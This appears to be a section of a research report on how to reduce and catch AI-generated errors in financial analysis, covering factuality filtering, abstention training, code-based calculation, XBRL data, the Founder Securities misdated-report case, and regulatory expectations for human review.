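Conformal factuality filtering deletes claims to meet a chosen reliability target. The system scores how well the evidence supports each claim and deletes every claim below a threshold. To set the threshold, researchers take a sample of answers with labelled claims and find, for each answer, the lowest threshold that removes all the unsupported ones. If an answer has supported claims scoring 0.9 and 0.6 and an unsupported one scoring 0.7, the threshold must be above 0.7, so the supported claim at 0.6 is deleted too. For a 95%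 target, the researchers choose a threshold high enough to remove every unsupported claim from about 95% of the sample answers.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on general questions that a system answered after several rounds of search, using Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. Before filtering, 56% to 76% of answers contained only supported claims. With the 95% target, the share rose to 96% to 97%. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the answers empty, and an empty answer counts as fully supported.

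The design probably made the filter harsher than necessary. Each threshold rested on 30 labelled answers, and with so few, the 95% rule amounts to taking the strictest threshold that any of them needed. The claim scores came from embedding similarity, which also does poorly as a detector for filings. With a better score, the filter would delete fewer good claims, though it still could not add anything to an answer.

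Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose reporting how often any claims remain after filtering and whether they are enough to answer the question. They also found that the guarantee fails when new questions differ from the labelled sample or when irrelevant text gets into the evidence. A bank would face the first problem whenever it added a new kind of document. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) found the same trade-off in agents that choose their own searches, where stricter targets left fewer answers with any claims in them.

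### Declining to answer

If the filing doesn't contain the requested figure, it can't be used to correct the answer, and the model should report that the figure is missing. The simplest method is to instruct the model to do so. This did not stop Llama 3.3 70B from hallucinating in BNY's test, though Nandula's ten models usually followed a similar instruction. *RealFin* (2026) gave models multiple-choice finance questions whose correct answer was "none of the above". Most general models did worse on these than on ordinary questions. Some finance models appeared to do well, but their explanations did not support the option they had chosen.

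Kamble and colleagues scored models on both answering and declining to answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends a slightly different pair of measures, how many questions a model answers and how many of those answers are wrong.

Training can change both numbers. In ordinary training for accuracy, a model loses nothing by guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn the same score. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong one. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess then earns on average

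p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

which beats declining only when p is above 50%. A firm that considers a wrong figure four times as bad as a right one is good could set the penalty at −4, and guessing would pay only above 80%.

The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on general questions with retrieved documents. The last column gives wrong answers as a share of the questions the model tried to answer.

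| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Declining scores the same as a wrong answer | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Declining scores 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

Compared with training for accuracy alone, the three-way reward reduced right answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20 points. Most analysts would probably accept that tradeoff. An older method, which trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it can't answer, lost far more right answers for each wrong answer it removed. On the same questions without documents, it cut Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from 48.1% to 21.9% but also cut its right answers from 30.6% to 14.5%.

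Both models are small and the questions weren't about filings, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a bank would gain. But the arithmetic of the reward applies to any subject.

### Calculating in code

A model that writes and runs a short program to do a division will not get the division wrong. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap*, tested how much this helps, using 95 annual reports from 19 Chinese liquor companies. The model first listed the figures and formulas it needed, then wrote Python code to do the calculation. If the code failed, the model received the error message and tried again, up to three times. The table shows the share of correct figures for this method and for step-by-step reasoning in text.

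| Figure requested | Qwen3-235B, text | Qwen3-235B, code | Qwen3-32B, text | Qwen3-32B, code | GPT-OSS-120B, text | GPT-OSS-120B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from a statement | 92.6% | 90.5% | 92.6% | 68.4% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Calculated from one statement | 74.6% | 79.7% | 51.1% | 60.4% | 80.4% | 78.0% |
| Calculated across statements | 29.3% | 42.7% | 12.6% | 26.5% | 42.1% | 59.8% |

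Code helped most when the inputs came from different statements. When the model only had to copy a figure, code either didn't help or made results worse, and the 32-billion-parameter model lost 24 points. Using code only for calculated figures therefore seems sensible.

Even with code, the best model got only 59.8% of the cross-statement figures right. A program that divides profit by closing equity when the formula requires average equity runs without an error message and returns a plausible percentage. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* found that when a model wrote code for FinQA, most of the remaining errors were in logic, such as giving a signed difference where the question required the absolute value. Only 9% came from retrieving the wrong facts, far below the share of data errors among agents that search the open web, probably because FinQA supplies a short extract.

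In *FinanceReasoning*, Tang, E and colleagues (2025) got similar gains by splitting the work between two models. DeepSeek-R1 answered 83.2% of their problems correctly on its own and 87.8% when it did the reasoning and another model wrote the program. GPT-4o, which also started at 83.2%, reached 91.6% with help from a library of 3,133 financial formulas written as Python functions. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that supplying the right formula can help at least as much as having a program do the arithmetic.

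### Reading figures from tagged data

Nandula judged answers against tags in XBRL, a format that records each number's name, period and unit. A system that reads these tags doesn't have to interpret a table's layout. Markelevich (2025), an accounting professor, and three colleagues asked a language model for 26 measures from 5,000 annual reports filed between 2014 and 2023, supplying the data in three formats. The table gives the error rates, with the overall rates taken from Lugo's *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*.

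| Format | All measures | Main statements | Notes | Scale errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 18.24% | 16.99% | 29.19% | 8.16% |
| Web page (HTML) | 15.75% | 14.70% | 28.45% | 5.81% |
| XBRL | 9.19% | 9.46% | 7.37% | 0.11% |

Scale errors almost disappeared because XBRL records amounts in full dollars, so there is no "in thousands" label for the model to miss. The error rate fell most for the notes to the accounts, by about three-quarters. Invented figures were rare, at under 2% when the model had the filing data, and most mistakes came from misreading real figures.

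XBRL US, which promotes the format, published Markelevich's summary, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily. It is less clear how far the finding applies to current models. Markelevich told Lugo that a newer version of Gemini made more mistakes in some areas, particularly with HTML, so a newer model may not close the gap.

With 9% of errors remaining, a model can still choose the wrong tag, much as Claude Opus 4.5 looked under the wrong fiscal year in Kim and Huang's database. Tagged data could supply both inputs for the invented company's gross margin, and a program could then divide them correctly, but it helps little with the prose in a summary. If the company mentions the acquisition's $30 million only in its MD&A, a system that reads only the tagged financial statements will report 4% growth and miss the reason for it.

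## Human review and errors that reached readers

Even when software checks a draft, a person usually signs it and is supposed to catch what the software missed. Some errors have got past these reviewers. Hardly anyone has measured how often this happens, though finance staff have many opinions about it.

### An old meeting with a new date

On 9 June 2026, the Chinese broker Founder Securities published a weekly report on the property market. Its summary stated that the State Council, China's cabinet, had called at a meeting on 7 June 2026 for new measures to reduce unsold housing and stabilise the market. Journalists who checked the government's website found that the wording matched a meeting held on 7 June 2024, according to *AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙” 券商投研乱象待治理* (2026), an article in the newspaper Economic Information Daily (经济参考报). The State Council held no such meeting on 7 June 2026, and its 5 June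 meeting did not deal with property.

The error mattered because the report used a two-year-old announcement as part of its evidence for the first claim in its title, that central and local government policy was gaining force.

Nobody has established the cause. People in the industry told the newspaper that AI was the likely cause, because language models typically make this kind of error, in which a text is complete and accurate except for its date. In their account, the analysts used an AI tool to collect material from the web and accepted a text whose date was already wrong. If that is right, the sentence matched its source but was false, so a detector comparing the two would have passed it.

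The model may also have changed the date, which Pawar and colleagues would class as temporal confusion. Or a person could have made the mistake without AI, since the day and month are the same and a search for the 7 June meeting could easily return the 2024 page. The headline of *虚构国务院楼市新政，方正证券AI写研报闹乌龙* (2026), from the news site Guancha (观察者网), attributes the error to AI, but the article offers no evidence for this.

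Founder had not explained the error by 17 June, a day after the 21st Century Business Herald sent it questions. 方正证券资讯 (2026) reposted the newspaper's article on an investor forum as *错把旧闻当新政！方正证券研报“大乌龙” 敲响AI投研合规警钟*. According to the article, Founder's report had disappeared from the data services Wind and iFinD. Journalists listed earlier penalties against the firm but reported none for this error.

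Two licensed analysts had signed the report, so at least two people could have checked the date. In 2020, according to Guancha, the securities regulator in Hunan province had already found that an analyst at Founder sent clients a report that the compliance department never reviewed. An AI tool may have produced the misdated sentence, but weak review could have let through a human error just as easily.

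Founder is probably not the only case. In October 2026 the Securities Association of China, the brokers' industry body, reported that some analysts had used false AI-generated content in public without verifying it. 人民财讯's newswire item on the report, *中证协报告：禁止分析师直接采信AI生成的未经核验内容* (2026), gives no names or numbers. The association's report covers business in 2025, so its examples may all be older than Founder's. In *AI是助手不是替身 研报责任主体仍是分析师*, a Securities Times commentary, 李剑峰 (Li Jianfeng, 2026) describes invented policy news and industry data published under analysts' names. These accounts show that such errors reach the market, but not how often.

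### What finance staff believe

The closest figure to a rate comes from a survey by Macabacus, which sells software that finance teams use with Microsoft 365. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The other 38% were confident that none had.

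The headline overstates the finding, because the respondents were individuals, not firms, and errors that reached only their own managers also counted. Macabacus surveyed its 75,000 users, but Randall does not report how many replied. People who have had trouble with AI may have been more likely to answer, and Macabacus, as a software company, has some interest in showing that its customers need better tools.

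Many of the 62% were also guessing. Randall writes that 46% of them chose an answer along the lines of "probably, but no one noticed". That would be about 29% of all respondents, leaving about a third who were surer that an error had got through. The article's wording doesn't quite rule out that the 46% is a share of all respondents, in which case only 16% were surer. The confident 38% may be wrong as well, because reviewers don't know about errors they missed.

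Even if every belief were correct, the survey result would be weak evidence of how often errors occur, because it is compatible with very different error rates. Suppose an analyst sends out 100 AI-assisted documents a year, and each has a 1% chance of containing an error that nobody catches. The chance of at least one such error that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An analyst who sends out ten documents a year would have the same 63% chance if each document had an almost 10% chance of containing such an error.

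The survey's questions about checking are more useful, since people can report their own habits better than errors they never saw. Among respondents, 85% spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated models and other content before it went to a client. But only 23% of firms had what Macabacus counted as comprehensive guardrails, meaning approved tools, accuracy checks, brand rules and a structured review. Among daily or weekly AI users, 36% worked at firms with no guardrails.

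AI had made 43% of analysts and associates more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of vice presidents, directors and managing directors. Randall takes this gap between junior and senior staff as a sign that errors are more likely to go unnoticed. It could also mean that more errors are caught, because a senior reviewer who distrusts a draft will probably read it more carefully.

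### Wider reports and less accurate forecasts

Analysts' forecasts can be compared with what companies later earn, so they are a better test of human judgment than opinions about errors. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026; first posted in December 2025 and since revised) uses the arrival of one AI tool to study changes in analysts' work. In December 2023, the data provider FactSet launched Mercury, an assistant that answers questions from its databases and draws charts, at no extra cost to existing subscribers.

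Xue and colleagues could not see who used Mercury, so they compared how reports that cited FactSet as a source changed after the launch with how other reports changed over the same period. Their sample had 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024. The share of reports that cited FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%.

GPT-4o-mini counted the different sources, topics and analytical methods in each report. After the launch, reports that cited FactSet had 26% more sources, 24% more topics and 21% more methods, relative to the other reports. They were also more likely to come out within three days of a company's results. Measures of repetition and readability did not change significantly, so the added material does not look like padding.

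The forecasts of earnings per share got worse, however. Xue and colleagues scored each one against other analysts' forecasts for the same company over the previous 90 days:

relative accuracy = (median error of all the analysts − this analyst's error) / standard deviation of the analysts' errors

An analyst who is off by 8 cents a share, when the median error is 10 cents and the standard deviation is 4 cents, gets a score of (10 − 8) / 4 = 0.5. After the launch, the score for reports citing FactSet fell by 0.157 relative to the others, which is just over a third of the whole-sample average of 0.435. In this example, the analyst would be about 0.6 cents further off. The reports citing FactSet also prompted less trading, by 21% of the average.

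Accuracy fell mainly among busy analysts, those who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. Analysts with lighter workloads showed little or no decline. Xue and colleagues conclude that the tool brought in more material than people had time to verify and combine. Reports also contained more conflicting signals after the launch, and reports with more conflicting signals had less accurate forecasts.

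They tested hallucination as another explanation. If the tool had filled the reports with false information, the positive and negative signals in them should have become worse at predicting earnings, but they did not. However, that test only detects errors common enough to change a report's overall balance of positive and negative signals. A wrong margin or a misdated meeting would rarely do that, so the reports could still have contained more false statements than before.

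The test for skipped review is even weaker. Xue and colleagues checked whether accuracy fell more in reports published within three days of results, and it did not. That makes haste a less likely cause, but an analyst can spend three weeks on a report without opening the source. Xue and colleagues' own explanation also depends on people having too little attention to verify the tool's output, which is hard to tell apart from poor review.

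A further comparison used a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees. The model received counts of the signals in each report, company accounts and recent forecasts, and its accuracy did not fall after the launch. Xue and colleagues take this as evidence that the information was sound and the people were overloaded. They may be right, but recent forecasts alone predict earnings well, and a model that relied mostly on them would lose little accuracy if the signals had got worse.

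Citing FactSet also doesn't mean that an analyst used Mercury. Some analysts will have used FactSet only for data, and others will have used ChatGPT without citing it. Xue and colleagues reasonably expect both to make the measured effects too small. The same analysis for Bloomberg, Refinitiv and Capital IQ showed no change, which is evidence against a general trend among data providers. Analysts still chose whether to use FactSet, so the study can't fully separate the tool's effect from a change in who used it or when.

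Earlier studies mostly found that AI helped. Xue and colleagues cite one on Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, in which access to AI was associated with better forecasts. They suggest that general chatbots save time on routine work, while Mercury adds material to read. Their sample ends in October 2024, and later tools may be better at ranking and reconciling the information they retrieve.

### What regulators ask of firms

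The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokers in the United States. In *GenAI*, a new section of its annual oversight report published in December 2025, FINRA takes the position that existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. Rule 3110, for example, requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business. The most common use of generative AI among FINRA's member firms was summarising documents and extracting information from them.

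On accuracy, the section contains suggestions that firms "may want to consider":

- testing a model's reliability and accuracy before using it;
- keeping logs of prompts and outputs, and a record of which model version was in use;
- having people review the outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias.

The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that the report creates no new legal obligations. DLA Piper (2025) reads it as a sign that FINRA still expects some human oversight, modified quality-control testing, or both. Neither law firm specifies how many outputs someone has to check, how closely, or what share of errors they may miss. A broker could meet the expectation DLA Piper describes by having an analyst look up every figure or a manager skim a sample each month.

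FINRA defines hallucinations as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. This definition covers more faults than a firm would find by checking only whether each claim has a source. For example, a supervisor could consider sentence (a) of the invented summary misleading because it omits the acquisition.

The Securities Association of China found that brokers generally had no defined limits on AI in research and no rules for the AI material analysts used. It called for internal controls to check whether AI content is true, logical and compliant, and for a ban on analysts adopting unverified AI data, opinions or conclusions. Li's commentary treats this as a new industry norm that leaves responsibility with the analyst who signs. Founder's analysts had also signed their report, and that did not keep its errors from reaching readers.

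### Whether review catches the errors

No published study seems to measure what share of AI errors a financial firm's reviewers catch before publication. FINRA's section cites no evidence on this, and the FinGround pilot provides none because nobody counted the errors that the analysts missed. ASIC's assessors found mistakes in AI summaries, but they were marking summaries of five submissions and did not have to clear a queue of reports before the market opened.

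A reviewer who spends 30 minutes on a report with 200 claims has an average of nine seconds per claim. That is enough to notice an absurd figure, but not to find the right table and see that a plausible margin uses the wrong year's revenue. Reviewers therefore have to choose which claims to check, and they are most likely to miss errors that look normal.

A firm could measure how well its reviewers catch errors fairly cheaply by planting wrong figures and omissions in AI drafts and counting how many the reviewers find under normal deadlines. If reviewers catch 75% of errors, and each catch is independent, the chance of finding all four errors in a draft is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Roughly two in three such reports would still go out with a mistake.

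After the Founder error, Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, proposed a narrower kind of review. Every policy and figure would carry a link to its original source, and a person would have to check key items such as policy dates and core data. This would probably have caught Founder's mistake, since journalists caught it with one look at the government's website.
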